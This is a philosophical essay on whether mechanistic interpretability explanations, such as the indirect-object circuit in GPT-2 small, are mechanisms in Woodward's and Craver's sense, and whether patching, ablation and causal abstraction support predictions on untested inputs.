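The set-up conditions describe the situation at the start. A wave of depolarisation is already spreading along the neuron, and there is more sodium outside the cell than inside. Channel proteins sit in the cell's membrane. Each has a corkscrew-shaped section with evenly spaced positive charges and a hairpin-shaped section with charges of its own. Four activities follow:

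1. The spreading depolarisation repels the positive charges in the corkscrew.
2. The corkscrew rotates, which opens a pore through the membrane.
3. The hairpin moves into the pore, where its charges make the channel selective for sodium.
4. Positively charged sodium ions move through the pore into the cell.

The termination conditions are a higher concentration of sodium inside the cell and a higher voltage. Scientists decide where a mechanism ends, and they stop here because they regard the depolarisation of the neuron's end as a single process. They also decide how much detail to include. Molecular neurobiologists accept repelling charges and bending proteins without further explanation and rarely go on to quantum physics.

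The IOI circuit fits this format well. Its entities are attention heads, its activities include attending and copying, and much of its organisation comes from the order of the layers. Machamer and colleagues were writing about biology and left open whether their account covers cognition. But they write that a computer program representing how cells make proteins becomes an actual mechanism once a machine runs it, though of a very different kind from the one in the cell. By that standard, a running neural network can be a mechanism too.

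### Sketches, schemata and complete descriptions

A complete description of a mechanism has no gaps between set-up and termination. If we write the mechanism as A → B → C, each arrow stands for an activity, and a missing arrow means we do not know how one stage produces the next.

Most descriptions of mechanisms are incomplete. A *schema* leaves out details that scientists know how to supply. For example, DNA → RNA → protein is a schema of protein synthesis. A *sketch* leaves out something that nobody yet knows. In 1953 the biochemist Paul Zamecnik drew a diagram of protein synthesis that included its energy source and its location in the cell. The diagram was only a sketch because it included nothing that would put the amino acids in the particular order that makes up a protein.

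James Watson's 1954 diagram filled that gap incorrectly. Watson adapted an idea from the physicist George Gamow and proposed that RNA has holes of various shapes, each of which fits a different amino acid. The order of the holes would determine the order of the amino acids. This was consistent with the evidence at the time. Researchers later found that the RNA in ribosomes, where most of a cell's RNA is concentrated, is very similar across species whose DNA differs greatly. RNA this similar was unlikely to have enough differently shaped holes to produce such different proteins.

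Machamer and colleagues still credit the hypothesis with making protein synthesis intelligible, because it showed how the process could possibly work. Showing how it actually works takes further evidence. Similarly, the three-step algorithm for the indirect object task shows how GPT-2 small could possibly choose "Mary", and the patching experiments are meant to show that it actually does so this way. The explanation is still partly a sketch, because it does not describe what the MLPs contribute, and the model cannot do the task without them.

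Leaving out details does not make a description apply more widely. In some viruses the sequence is RNA → protein, and in retroviruses it is RNA → DNA → RNA → protein. Both schemata are as abstract as DNA → RNA → protein, but they are true of far fewer organisms. Similarly, calling a name mover head a "copying head" describes it more abstractly but gives us no evidence that it copies anything except names.

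### Regular under the same conditions

Machamer and colleagues call mechanisms regular because they always, or nearly always, work in the same way "under the same conditions". That qualification limits the claim considerably. For the sodium channel, the conditions include the temperature, the acidity and the absence of interfering drugs, though textbooks often omit them. When a local anaesthetic blocks the channel, the four steps no longer describe what happens.

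The same restriction applies to their claims about what would happen if something were different. They write that if one base in a stretch of DNA were changed "and the protein synthesis mechanism operated as usual", the resulting protein would bind more tightly. With the quoted clause, they assume that the change leaves the rest of the mechanism working normally, which we would need to know before we could extrapolate.

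Biologists can use the genetic code to predict the order of amino acids in a protein from the order of bases in its gene, even if nobody has studied that gene before. This works because cells translate each group of three bases in nearly the same way whatever the rest of the gene contains.

We could compare a prompt to a gene, since the weights that process it never change. But a prompt could also be more like the temperature around a sodium channel, which affects whether the parts behave as described. Machamer and colleagues do not settle which comparison is better. They avoid the word "input" because they consider most set-up conditions parts of the mechanism, not things fed into it.

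When a prediction fails, they recommend finding out which assumption was wrong. The scientist may have been mistaken about the set-up conditions, in which case the schema can survive, or the schema may need revision. This is sensible advice for biologists, but a failed extrapolation then need not refute a circuit explanation, because its defenders can reply that the new prompt changed the conditions. Unless they specified those conditions beforehand, the explanation gave no definite prediction about that prompt.

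### Which parts belong to the mechanism

A neuron contains many things that play no role in depolarisation, and a network contains many components that play no role in a given task. In *Explaining the Brain* (2007), Craver proposed a test called mutual manipulability for deciding which parts belong to a mechanism. A part belongs if two things are true:

- Some intervention on the part changes the behaviour of the whole.
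- Some intervention on the behaviour of the whole changes what the part does.

Sodium channels pass both halves of the test. Blocking them prevents depolarisation, and triggering a signal in the neuron opens them. The sound of a heartbeat fails the first half, because muffling it does not affect how the heart pumps. A computer's power supply fails the second half of the test for being part of the IOI mechanism. Cutting the power stops the model from answering, but changing the names in the prompt does not affect the power supply.

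Circuit researchers run both kinds of experiment. They patch a head and measure how the answer changes, and they change the prompt and observe what the head does. The test could still miss some parts. For example, disabling a backup name mover head may have little effect while the regular name mover heads still work.

The test extends Woodward's idea of an intervention from causes to parts, and critics argue that the idea does not transfer. Woodward requires an intervention on X to affect Y only through X. But a neuron's depolarisation consists partly of what its sodium channels do, so changing the whole already involves changing some of its parts, rather than causing them to change later.

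Craver, Glennan and Povich responded with a new version based on matched experiments in *Constitutive Relevance & Mutual Manipulability Revisited*. Baumgartner and Casini criticise this version too, in *Constitution, Non-Causal Explanation, and Demarcation*. *Rethinking interlevel experiments* accepts that the new version removes the incoherence, but argues that it does so by reducing the relation between a mechanism and its parts to causal mediation. On this reading, a part belongs to the mechanism if it transmits some of the starting conditions' effect on the outcome.

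If that were right, it would make little difference to interpretability researchers, because activation patching already measures how much of a prompt's effect passes through a component. A more serious limitation is that each version of the test identifies only the parts that matter on the inputs used in the experiment. A head that transmits nothing on the IOI templates could matter on another kind of sentence.

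### Woodward on invariance and modularity

Other philosophers define mechanisms by the laws their parts obey. Stuart Glennan, for example, describes a mechanism as a complex system whose parts interact "according to direct causal laws". Woodward (2002), in *What Is a Mechanism?*, agrees with Machamer and colleagues that few mechanisms involve anything that deserves to be called a law. But he thinks the notion of production needs a more general explanation than a list of activities. He proposes that the relations between the parts must be invariant under at least some interventions.

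He begins with a block sliding down a slope. Gravity pulls the block downhill, and friction resists. If the slope makes an angle θ with the ground, the block's acceleration is

a = g sin θ − μg cos θ,

where g is the strength of gravity and μ measures how rough the two surfaces are. The first term comes from gravity and the second from friction, which equals μ times the force pressing the block against the slope. This rule about friction is only approximate, and it breaks down if the force is very large. But it holds across a range of forces, which is all that invariance requires.

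Woodward's second requirement is modularity, which here means that each part can in principle change without changing the others. Greasing the slope lowers μ but doesn't affect gravity. Moving the apparatus somewhere with weaker gravity reduces the force on the slope, but friction is still μ times that force.

Modularity makes it possible to predict the result of combined changes. Suppose the slope is at 30 degrees, μ is 0.3 and g is 9.8 metres per second squared. The block then accelerates at about 2.4 metres per second squared. Adding enough grease to lower μ to 0.1 raises the acceleration to 4.1. On the Moon, where g is about 1.6, the ungreased slope gives 0.4. Someone who had tested the greased slope only on Earth and the ungreased slope on the Moon could calculate that a greased slope on the Moon would give about 0.7. This prediction about an untested case assumes that grease and gravity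 do not alter each other's effects.

Woodward combines these ideas into four necessary conditions for an acceptable model of a mechanism:

1. The model describes an organised set of parts.
2. A generalisation that is invariant under interventions describes the behaviour of each part.
3. Each of these generalisations can change independently of the others.
4. The model shows how the overall result would vary if someone changed the input to a part, or the part itself.

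His biological example is how the bacterium *E. coli* digests lactose, a sugar. The bacterium makes the necessary enzymes only when lactose is present. Otherwise, a repressor protein binds to the DNA next to the enzyme genes and blocks them. Lactose switches the genes on by preventing this block, because a substance formed from lactose disables the repressor.

This is awkward for anyone who explains production by listing activities such as pushing, bonding and diffusing. Each step may match a listed activity, but the overall relation between lactose and the enzymes does not, and there is no obvious transfer of energy from one to the other. Woodward can still count the relation as causal, because intervening to add or remove lactose changes whether the bacterium makes the enzymes.

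The model also predicts what happens when biologists alter one part. If a mutation stops bacteria from making the repressor but leaves their enzyme genes intact, they should make the enzymes whether or not lactose is present, and they do. If lactose acted directly on the enzyme genes instead, disabling the repressor should not have this effect. The experiment can distinguish the two models because the mutation doesn't change how the enzyme genes work.

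Woodward is more doubtful about psychology. Psychologists often draw the mind as boxes connected by arrows, but they rarely give convincing evidence that one box could be changed independently of the others. He considers this a reason to doubt that the diagrams describe real mechanisms. The same question arises for a diagram that sorts attention heads into seven classes, because the backup name mover heads show that disabling one class can change what another does.

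Cartwright's *Modularity* argues that causal systems need not be modular. Woodward himself, in *Mechanistic Explanation*, agrees with the philosopher John Dupré that many biological systems probably need less mechanical explanations. A network that violated modularity would therefore still contain causes, but we would lose the justification for combining separate results, as in the greased slope on the Moon.

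### Must a mechanism be regular?

The philosopher Jim Bogen accepts much of what Machamer and colleagues wrote about activities, but in *Regularities and Causality; Generalizations and Causal Explanations* (2005) he argues that a cause can produce an effect without doing so regularly. One of his examples is the release of neurotransmitters, the chemicals that carry signals from one neuron to the next. An electrical signal reaches the end of a neuron, calcium flows in, and small sacs then release the neurotransmitters. This process fails more often than it succeeds, but neuroscientists still use it to explain the releases that do occur.

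Bogen thinks some causes may operate irregularly, so he calls it "an article of faith" that each failure has a hidden cause and that the process would look regular if we knew enough.

His positive view comes from the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe. In *Causally productive activities* (2008), he imagines a tent that collapses while the wind is blowing. If the wind caused the collapse, it did so by blowing the tent down. For Anscombe, the general word "cause" gets its meaning from specific verbs such as "blow down", "scrape" and "burn". We can therefore distinguish causes from coincidences without a general test, by finding out what the things involved did.

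Bogen applies this to Mr Jones and the birth control pills. Woodward would ask whether Jones would have become pregnant without them. Bogen thinks it is enough to know what the pills do, without any claim about what would have happened otherwise. They suppress hormones needed to release an egg, thicken the mucus in the cervix and make the uterus unsuitable for a fertilised egg. Jones has no ovaries, cervix or uterus, so the pills cannot prevent pregnancy in his case.

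In the earlier *What We Talk About When We Talk About Causality* (2001), Bogen also argued that good causal explanations exist for chaotic effects that lack the regularities Woodward requires. He added that claims about what would happen under ideal interventions are neither true nor false.

Woodward answered Bogen and Machamer in *Counterfactuals and Causal Explanation*. Someone who says that a match would light if struck is making a claim about the match and the striking, so asking how the match came to be struck misunderstands the claim. Such claims are still meaningful when a process is random, because we can ask how probable an outcome would be after an intervention.

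Woodward also thinks mechanists need these claims to connect the stages of a mechanism. Suppose a dog bites a man's right hand just before he sets off a bomb, so he presses the button with his left hand. The bite led him to use his left hand, and his left hand set off the bomb. But the bite did not cause the explosion, because he would have pressed the button anyway. A chain of productive steps therefore does not guarantee that the first step made any difference to the last. Woodward can explain why the bite was not a cause by asking what would have happened without it, and he asks how mechanists would explain this.

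Researchers often trace circuits backwards from one head to another. But even if head A affects head B, and head B affects the answer, A may not affect the answer, so researchers also have to test A's effect on the answer.

Krickel, in *A Regularist Approach to Mechanistic Type-Level Explanation*, tries to accommodate Bogen's cases without giving up regularity. Holly Andersen had suggested that an unreliable mechanism still counts as regular if it succeeds at a steady rate, or if we can identify what interferes when it fails. Krickel objects that the rate of neurotransmitter release varies between neurons and over time, and that scientists often do not know what interferes. She proposes that a mechanism explains a general phenomenon if at least one of two comparisons holds:

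- The mechanism produces this phenomenon more often than it produces any other.
- This mechanism produces the phenomenon more often than any other mechanism does.

Cancer shows why the second comparison is useful. Most cells with damaged DNA never form a tumour, but DNA damage can still explain cancer if tumours usually arise from it. This explanation lets us infer the probable cause of a tumour we have found, but even if it is true, it is much less useful for predicting whether a damaged cell will produce one.

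GPT-2 small always gives the same scores for the same prompt, so whatever makes it fail on an IOI prompt must lie in the prompt and the weights. But Bogen's distinction between production and regularity still matters. If he is right, a researcher can correctly explain how the model produced "Mary" on one prompt without learning anything about the next. Woodward also requires some generalisation to hold across a range of cases, but he does not require that range to include any particular new prompt.

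Bogen also quotes Craver's warning that scientists often use words such as "activate", "inhibit" and "encode" as fillers, which indicate that something happens without describing what. Verbs like "record" and "copy" can be fillers too in a circuit explanation. Researchers can always replace such a verb with the network's exact arithmetic, but it is harder to show that the verb is still a fair summary of that arithmetic on other prompts.

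### Mechanisms and surface laws

The ideal gas law relates pressure, volume and temperature without mentioning molecules. Philosophers call such a law phenomenological. Woodward and Michael Rescorla object that mechanists must deny that such a law explains anything, although scientists routinely use it in explanations. Siegel and Craver (2023), in *Phenomenological Laws and Mechanistic Explanations*, reply that Woodward and Rescorla confuse two questions.

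Suppose Anna heats a balloon with a hair dryer until it pops. The gas law helps explain why it popped, because heating the gas made it expand. This is an *etiological* explanation, which cites earlier causes. But the law can't explain why gases expand when heated, because it only restates that fact mathematically. For that we need a *constitutive* explanation, which describes the parts of the gas and how they move.

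Siegel and Craver say that mechanists can accept both. They use Woodward's account to decide which causes are relevant in an etiological explanation, and they see the study of mechanisms as an extension of his work. They reject constitutive explanations that treat the system as a black box, such as the claim that a sleeping pill works because it has a "dormitive virtue". A constitutive explanation must reveal something about the mechanism, though it need not include every detail.

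A behavioural fit can explain a model's individual answers. For example, the rule "complete the sentence with the name that occurs once" explains why the model answered "Mary" to a prompt in which "John" occurred twice and "Mary" once. The rule cannot explain why the model follows it, and the circuit is supposed to supply that explanation.

The circuit will not necessarily predict more accurately, but the gas law suggests how it might. The usual derivation of the law from molecular theory assumes that molecules take up almost no space and exert almost no force on each other except when they collide. Neither is true of a highly compressed gas, so a physicist who knows the derivation can expect the law to fail there. Someone who had only measured gases at ordinary pressures would not have this reason to expect a failure. Researchers could get a similar warning from a circuit explanation if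 it identified what the behavioural rule depends on and they could tell when a new prompt removed it.

### What interpretability researchers do with the philosophy

Interpretability research that draws on these accounts uses them mainly to define the field or to justify its experiments, and much less to argue that a circuit explanation will hold on untested inputs.

Saphra and Wiegreffe distinguish four uses of the word "mechanistic" in interpretability. The narrowest technical use requires a causal claim about the model, while another refers to a particular community of researchers. So calling a study mechanistic does not show that it has found a mechanism in any philosopher's sense, or that its findings hold for new inputs.

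Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, propose a stricter definition. For them, mechanistic interpretability is the practice of producing explanations with four properties:

- *Model-level*: they explain the network itself.
- *Ontic*: they refer to things that really exist in the network.
- *Causal-mechanistic*: they describe how causes lead step by step to the output, and do not merely report correlations.
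- *Falsifiable*: tests could show them to be wrong.

They call an explanation behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the model, and explanatorily faithful if the intermediate values it predicts at each layer also closely match the model's own. Two algorithms could agree on every answer while only one matched the model's intermediate steps. Explanatory faithfulness would therefore be a better test of whether GPT-2 small looks for repeated names or for the subject of a clause.

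Ayonrinde and Jaburi come closer than most to a claim about untested inputs. They hold that what needs explaining about a network is how it generalises to unseen data, and that understanding includes being able to predict future data. But they define explanatory faithfulness over a data distribution D, so an explanation could match every intermediate value on D and none outside it and still meet the definition. They also argue that networks which generalise contain structure that can be described briefly, which gives some reason to expect an explanation to hold outside D. They conjecture that people can understand this structure, which they call the Principle of Explanatory Optimism and regard as a precondition for the field's success.

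Others use the philosophy mainly to guide or justify research methods. Millière and Buckner draw on Woodward to explain that interpretability researchers need interventions because a correlation between an activation and some property of the text does not show that the model uses that property. Marcin Rabiza's *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI* (2024) recommends dividing a network into parts, finding out what each does and working out how they work together. Lena Kästner and Barnaby Crook argued in 2024 that the field seeks mechanistic explanations in the philosophers' sense. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues adopt this view in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025), and cite Kästner and Crook for the idea that researchers should coordinate many experimental methods, as other scientists do. These recommendations concern how to find mechanisms and do not establish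 that a mechanism found on some inputs will operate on others.

Williams and colleagues offer two pieces of advice. The first is to judge a way of dividing a network into parts by how well it supports understanding, prediction and intervention for the purpose at hand. Researchers often look for the one true division, and they worry when a method yields broader or finer components depending on its settings. Biologists, by contrast, study organs, cells and molecules without deciding that one level is the real one. On this view, an explanation has to support prediction, and calling something a mechanism does not show that it does.

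Second, they advise researchers to stop treating mechanistic and behavioural research as opposites, a contrast they call "at best, misleading". Researchers already measure behaviour whenever they patch a component and look at the model's answer. Behaviour also shows what needs explaining and can count against a proposed mechanism. Williams and colleagues want more studies of unusual inputs and of patterns in models' failures, because different algorithms tend to fail in different ways.

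The sentence "Mary was happy" is an input of this kind, because it separates the rule about repeated names from the rule about subjects. A researcher could find out how GPT-2 small completes the longer prompt without examining the model's internals, and the result would be evidence about the mechanism. Behavioural evidence can therefore support a circuit explanation as well as a behavioural fit. A fair test of the extrapolation claim would give both the same observations of behaviour on D and measure whether the internal evidence improves predictions outside D.

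## Do patching and ablation count as interventions in Woodward's sense?

Most of the internal evidence for a circuit comes from patching and ablation. If these are interventions in Woodward's sense, they can show that a component causes the model's answers. They generally meet his conditions when the variable is a component's whole output. Problems arise when researchers describe that output as a piece of information, such as "which name occurred twice", and claim to have changed only that information.

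### One patch and four conditions

A biologist who deletes a gene or stimulates a region of the brain rarely knows everything the procedure affects. People who experiment on neural networks have much better control. They can set any internal value exactly and rerun the same deterministic network on the same prompt, with and without the change. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, write that researchers can measure and manipulate a network's smallest variables "with perfect precision and accuracy".

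One example is a patch to a single name mover head in GPT-2 small. Let X be the head's output at the final word of the John and Mary prompt, and let Y be the margin by which the model scores "Mary" above "John". The patch replaces X with the head's output on a sentence about three other people, to test the generalisation that Y depends on X.

- **M1** (the patch alone changes X) holds by construction. The program overwrites whatever the head computed, so the new value owes nothing to the head's usual causes.
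- **M2** (the change should make a difference to Y) depends on the experimenter. If the replacement came from another sentence whose right answer is "Mary", the generalisation might predict no change, and the patch would not test it.
- **M3** (the patch affects Y only through X) holds by construction if X is the head's entire output. The program writes nowhere else, and the sentence about the other people went through the model in a separate run.
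- **M4** (the patch is not correlated with other causes of Y) depends on the design of the experiment, but is easy to secure.

An experimenter could violate M4 by choosing each replacement after looking at the prompt, but pairing sentences at random prevents this. Comparing each patched run with an unpatched run of the same prompt also helps, because everything before the patch is then identical in both runs. The same reasoning applies to ablation.

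The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Causation and Manipulability* contrasts M1 to M4 with a looser "setting" conception, on which intervening just means assigning a value to a variable in the equations, even if no possible process could do so. The two conceptions can differ for a barometer, but they almost coincide for a neural network, because the computer runs the equations and a program can assign any value in them. But neither conception requires that the model could reach the resulting state by itself.

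### Fat-handed interventions

Philosophers call an intervention fat-handed if it directly changes something besides its target, as a thick finger on a piano might press two keys. Giving patients a drug is fat-handed if it also makes them hopeful, but giving other patients a placebo usually solves this problem.

In a 2016 discussion of Craver's mutual manipulability test, Michael Baumgartner and Alexander Gebharter argued that some interventions are unavoidably fat-handed. Changing a whole mechanism already involves changing some of its parts, so an intervention on the whole cannot satisfy M3 with respect to those parts.

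In 2015, Woodward dealt with a related objection by relaxing his conditions on interventions for variables that cannot vary separately even in principle. Baumgartner and Gebharter instead argue that if every known way of changing a phenomenon also directly changes a certain part, the best explanation may be that the phenomenon partly consists of what that part does.

In neural networks, fat-handedness mostly has another source. As Geiger and colleagues explain, ordinary interventions replace a variable entirely, so they cannot isolate a quantity that the network spreads over neurons it also uses for other quantities. Suppose a translation model stores whether someone is a doctor (d) and whether they are male (m) in two neurons:

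a = d + m
b = d − m

For a male doctor, d and m are both 1, so a = 2 and b = 0. A researcher who wants to change only d might copy the value of neuron a from a sentence about a man who is not a doctor, for which a = 1 and b = −1. After the patch, a = 1 and b = 0. Since d is (a + b)/2 and m is (a − b)/2, both now equal 0.5. The patch has changed both variables and given each a value it never normally takes.

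The researcher can avoid this by calculating d and m from the neurons, replacing d, and converting back, which gives a = 1 and b = −1 as intended. This procedure is a distributed interchange intervention, which applies an invertible map to a layer's activations, swaps the relevant coordinates and then applies the inverse map. Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns the map, usually a rotation, by training on swaps for which a proposed algorithm specifies the right answer.

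A rotation can separate the two features only if the model stores them in different directions. A model trained only on male doctors might use one direction for both "doctor" and "male", and then no patch along it could change one without changing the other. A layer also has no more perpendicular directions than neurons. If the model represents more features than the layer has neurons, moving along one feature's direction will slightly change the readings of others.

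A patch of this kind is still a proper intervention on the activation along that direction, but calling it an intervention on "doctor" is a mistake. This matters for extrapolation because a prediction about a female doctor depends on which description is right.

### States the model never reaches

A patch combines values from two runs, and may produce a state that no single run would. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, call such states divergent. Their first example is a layer of two neurons whose natural states fill a disc of radius r. The states (r, 0) and (0, r) both lie on its edge. A patch that takes the first coordinate from (r, 0) and the second from (0, r) produces (r, r), which is about 1.41r from the centre and so outside the disc. Such patches are guaranteed to stay inside the region of natural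 states only if every combination of naturally occurring coordinates also occurs naturally. Among convex shapes, only boxes aligned with the axes have this property.

The researchers then examined three methods that people use on language models:

- adding the average difference between two kinds of input to a state;
- replacing a state with its reconstruction by a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations down into features;
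- swapping part of a state using DAS.

They compared natural and altered states by earth mover's distance, which measures how far one set of points must be moved to turn it into the other. For all three methods, the altered states were farther from the natural states than two sets of natural states were from each other.

Divergence can be harmless. If the next layer multiplies its input h by a matrix W, and the patch adds a vector v for which Wv = 0, then W(h + v) = Wh and the layer's output is unchanged. Divergence is also harmless if later layers use only the sign of a quantity and the patch changes only its size.

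Grant and colleagues call divergence pernicious when it sets off computations that don't happen in natural runs. In one of their examples, a network classifies inputs by the sign of

y = h₁ − h₂ + ½h₃ + ½h₄.

On natural inputs h₁ always equals h₂, so their terms cancel and the answer depends on h₃ and h₄. The state (1, 1, 1, 1) gives y = 1, and the state (3, 3, −1, −1) gives y = −1. Copying only h₂ from the second state into the first gives (1, 3, 1, 1) and y = −1. The patch flips the answer to that of the second input, as it would if h₂ carried the decision, but on natural inputs changes in h₂ never affect the answer. The researchers think such exact cancellation is unlikely in practical models.

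This patch satisfies M1 to M4, and h₂ is a cause of y by Woodward's minimal test, since changing h₂ alone changes y. An intervention can also produce an unnatural combination without being faulty. The nail through the barometer's dial can hold the reading high while the air pressure is low, which is why the experiment is informative. But the patch shows only what happens when h₂ changes and h₁ does not. On a new prompt both would presumably change together, as they do on the old ones, so a prediction based on the patch would be wrong.

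A patch can also have effects that the test doesn't detect. In another network constructed by Grant and colleagues, a patch activates a unit that no natural input activates. The network gives the expected answer, so the experiment seems to have worked. But if a signal from elsewhere in the input rises to 0.8, the patched network switches to a third answer, which no natural state would produce at that signal level. They call this a dormant behavioural change, and note that finding every such change would require testing all possible contexts, which is infeasible.

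Their partial remedy is to train DAS with a penalty that pulls patched states towards natural ones with the same values of the algorithm's variables. On an artificial task with ten classes, replacing the usual training objective with such a penalty reduced the earth mover's distance from 0.032 to 0.007. Swaps gave the expected answer more than 99 per cent of the time with either objective. They also trained 30 maps and tested them on classes absent from the training data. Maps that produced more divergence did worse, and divergence accounted for 73 per cent of the variance in accuracy.

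This is some evidence that keeping patches realistic helps their results carry over to new inputs. But the task was very simple, and the 30 maps came from three training methods, so other differences between the methods could explain part of the correlation. Grant and colleagues also have no general way to tell harmful from harmless divergence, and they caution that reducing divergence does not necessarily remove hidden pathways.

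### Components that compensate

Ablating a component can have little effect even if the component normally contributes a lot to the model's output. Millière and Buckner, in *Interventionist Methods for Interpreting Deep Neural Networks*, cite several studies in which researchers disabled many attention heads without much loss of performance. Some of those heads may have been useless. In other cases, different components may have compensated for the loss, as the backup name mover heads do in the IOI circuit.

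In 2023 Thomas McGrath and colleagues found that when they ablated one attention layer of a language model, a later layer often compensated. They named this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grew new heads. It happened even in models trained without dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training and might have taught it to compensate. In 2024 Cody Rushing and Neel Nanda found similar self-repair after ablating single heads in several families of models. The repair was incomplete, varied from prompt to prompt, and sometimes overshot.

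Part of the explanation is that the model rescales the residual stream to a standard size before computing its scores, so removing one contribution can magnify the others. Callum McDougall and colleagues found another cause in 2023. One of the negative name mover heads lowers the score of a name that earlier heads have promoted. If researchers ablate those earlier heads, this head has less to suppress, so the margin falls by less than they would expect.

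Redundancy causes a similar problem. Grant and colleagues cite 2025 work by Hang Chen and colleagues, who describe parts of circuits as logic gates. If two heads form an OR gate, either is enough, so a researcher who ablates them one at a time will conclude that neither matters.

Compensation doesn't violate M3, because the later component responds to the change in X, so its response is one of the ways X affects Y. But the ablation then measures the head's effect after compensation, rather than its normal contribution. Suppose a head adds 2.0 to the margin, and a later head adds an extra 1.4 when the first is ablated. The margin falls by only 0.6, which is the correct estimate of what would happen without the head. To recover the 2.0, researchers have to keep the later head at its original value during the ablation. This matches Woodward's test for a *direct* cause, in which every other variable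 stays fixed.

Self-repair is a greater problem for modularity, the requirement that one part can change without altering how the others work. The philosopher Sandra Mitchell raised the biological version in a 2008 paper on exporting causal knowledge. An organism may develop almost normally after biologists knock out a gene, because the rest of its genetic network reorganises. Biologists then learn little from the knockout about what the gene does in an intact organism. Mitchell argued that such cases raise both practical and conceptual questions for Woodward's account.

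The comparison with neural networks is only partly right, because ablation does not rewire a network. Each later head applies the same function as before to a different input, so modularity holds for the exact functions that the components compute. It fails for summaries such as "this head contributes little on IOI prompts", which may be true only while the name mover heads are working. Circuit diagrams consist of such summaries, so researchers cannot assume that effects measured one at a time will combine as simply as the effects of grease and weak gravity did for the sliding block.

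### Causal abstraction

Causal abstraction is a formal theory of when a simple causal model correctly describes a more complicated one. The simple model could be an algorithm with three variables, and the complicated one a network with millions. Let L be the network and H the algorithm. A map τ translates states of the network into states of the algorithm, and a map ω does the same for interventions. The algorithm is an abstraction of the network if, for every intervention i that ω covers,

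τ(result of running L with i) = result of running H with ω(i).

Researchers will get the same answer whether they intervene on the network and translate the result or translate the intervention and run the algorithm with it.

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, illustrate the theory with a task that psychologists have given to infants and chimpanzees. The subject sees two pairs of objects and has to judge whether the pairs show the same relation. The answer is yes if both pairs match or if neither does. An algorithm for this has three steps:

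1. Let B₁ be true if the first two objects are the same.
2. Let B₂ be true if the last two are the same.
3. Answer yes if B₁ and B₂ have the same value.

They also construct a small network for the task. If each input x is 0 or 1, its first hidden layer computes

h₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂), h₂ = max(0, x₂ − x₁),
h₃ = max(0, x₃ − x₄), h₄ = max(0, x₄ − x₃).

When the first pair matches, h₁ and h₂ are both 0. Otherwise one of them is 1. We can therefore translate "h₁ equals h₂" as "B₁ is true", and likewise "h₃ equals h₄" as "B₂ is true". The remaining layers compute whether the two pairs show the same relation.

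Researchers test the translation with interchange interventions, which are activation patches carried out on the network and the algorithm in parallel. In the base input (1, 1, 0, 1), the first pair matches and the second doesn't, so the output is no. In the source input (1, 0, 0, 0), the first pair doesn't match. Copying h₁ and h₂ from the source changes the base input's hidden layer from (0, 0, 0, 1) to (1, 0, 0, 1). The network then outputs yes, as it would if neither pair matched. In the algorithm, copying B₁ from the source makes B₁ and B₂ both false, so it outputs yes too.

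Interchange intervention accuracy, or IIA, is the proportion of such swaps on which the two agree. For N swaps, the definition that Huang and colleagues use amounts to

IIA = (1/N) × Σ [network's answer after swap i = algorithm's answer after swap i],

where each bracket counts as 1 if the answers are equal and 0 if not. Guessing would score about 50 per cent on a balanced yes-or-no task. Researchers still use IIA as a graded measure of faithfulness, as Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, describes it. But the theory does not specify which interventions to test, as *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) points out. An IIA of 100 per cent on one set of inputs therefore leaves open what would happen on another.

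B₁ and B₂ are harder to find in trained networks than in this constructed one. When researchers trained a network on the same task, they could not match B₁ and B₂ to separate groups of neurons. They found the two only after rotating the activations. If a rotation is acceptable, we need to know which other maps are acceptable.

### When any algorithm passes

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that without some restriction on the map, the test becomes trivial. Any network that solves a task then counts as implementing *every* algorithm for that task. The proof also needs four other assumptions:

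- The possible inputs are countable, as strings of text are.
- Different inputs never produce the same state in any layer.
- Every layer has some state that would lead to each possible output.
- The network has enough room for the algorithm's variables, in the right order.

The result depends heavily on the second assumption. If each state identifies the input that produced it, a sufficiently complicated map can relabel the states so that any chosen variable appears among them. The map itself can then perform the algorithm's computation.

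Sutter and colleagues also tried this on the indirect object task, using Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. Their algorithm checks whether the names follow the order ABAB or ABBA and picks the answer accordingly. With a flexible non-linear map, IIA reached 100 per cent even on models with random weights, which could not do the task. With a linear map, IIA roughly followed the model's progress at the task and approached 100 per cent only in the fully trained model.

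In practice, the researchers could not make every algorithm fit. On the task with two pairs, one algorithm stores the first object and computes everything else in a single step. Its IIA stayed near 50 per cent even with the non-linear map. But when they trained the map on only 1,000 examples, IIA on those examples exceeded 99 per cent. They concluded that the map probably lacked the capacity to learn the complicated function that the proof describes.

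These results are awkward for anyone who relies on Woodward's account alone. A swap under a contrived map is still a real manipulation, and the answers change as the algorithm predicts. Geiger and colleagues accept this, writing that on a minimal interventionist picture such an implementation "looks impeccable". They describe a circuit that first checks whether objects one and two are the same, then computes the final answer directly from all four objects. It never separately computes B₂, which is whether objects three and four are the same. But the circuit's two variables still determine B₂, which is true exactly when they are equal, so under the right map the circuit implements the three-step algorithm. Changing B₁ while leaving B₂ alone, however, requires rewriting how the circuit computes its second variable, which is a much stranger operation than setting a value.

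They reply that an implementation need not be a good explanation. We usually want to know what the system will do next, not only to explain a fixed list of inputs and outputs. They expect a mapping to help with this only if the algorithm's variables correspond to something "native to how the system works". Allowing only linear maps is one way to look for such variables. They know of no causal variable in a pretrained large language model that requires a non-linear map, although researchers have found non-linear encodings in small recurrent networks. Sutter and colleagues, more cautiously, recommend linear maps where there is reason to think the model encodes the relevant features linearly. Elsewhere, they see no principled way to trade a map's accuracy against its complexity.

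Geiger and colleagues' reply is reasonable as an account of explanation, but it supports the extrapolation claim less than it may seem to. If success on new inputs shows which mapping is right, then a high IIA on old inputs is not enough to predict that success, and researchers have to test the mapping on new inputs as well.

Sutter and colleagues ran a small test of this kind, training their maps on one set of names and evaluating them on another. On a randomly initialised model with 410 million parameters, even the complex maps failed with the new names. On the trained model, the non-linear map still scored 100 per cent and the linear map remained fairly accurate. Changing the names therefore distinguished a model that had learned the task from one that had not, but the change was modest because the new names appeared in the same kinds of sentence as the old ones.

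## If the weights never change, how can a circuit explanation fail on new inputs?

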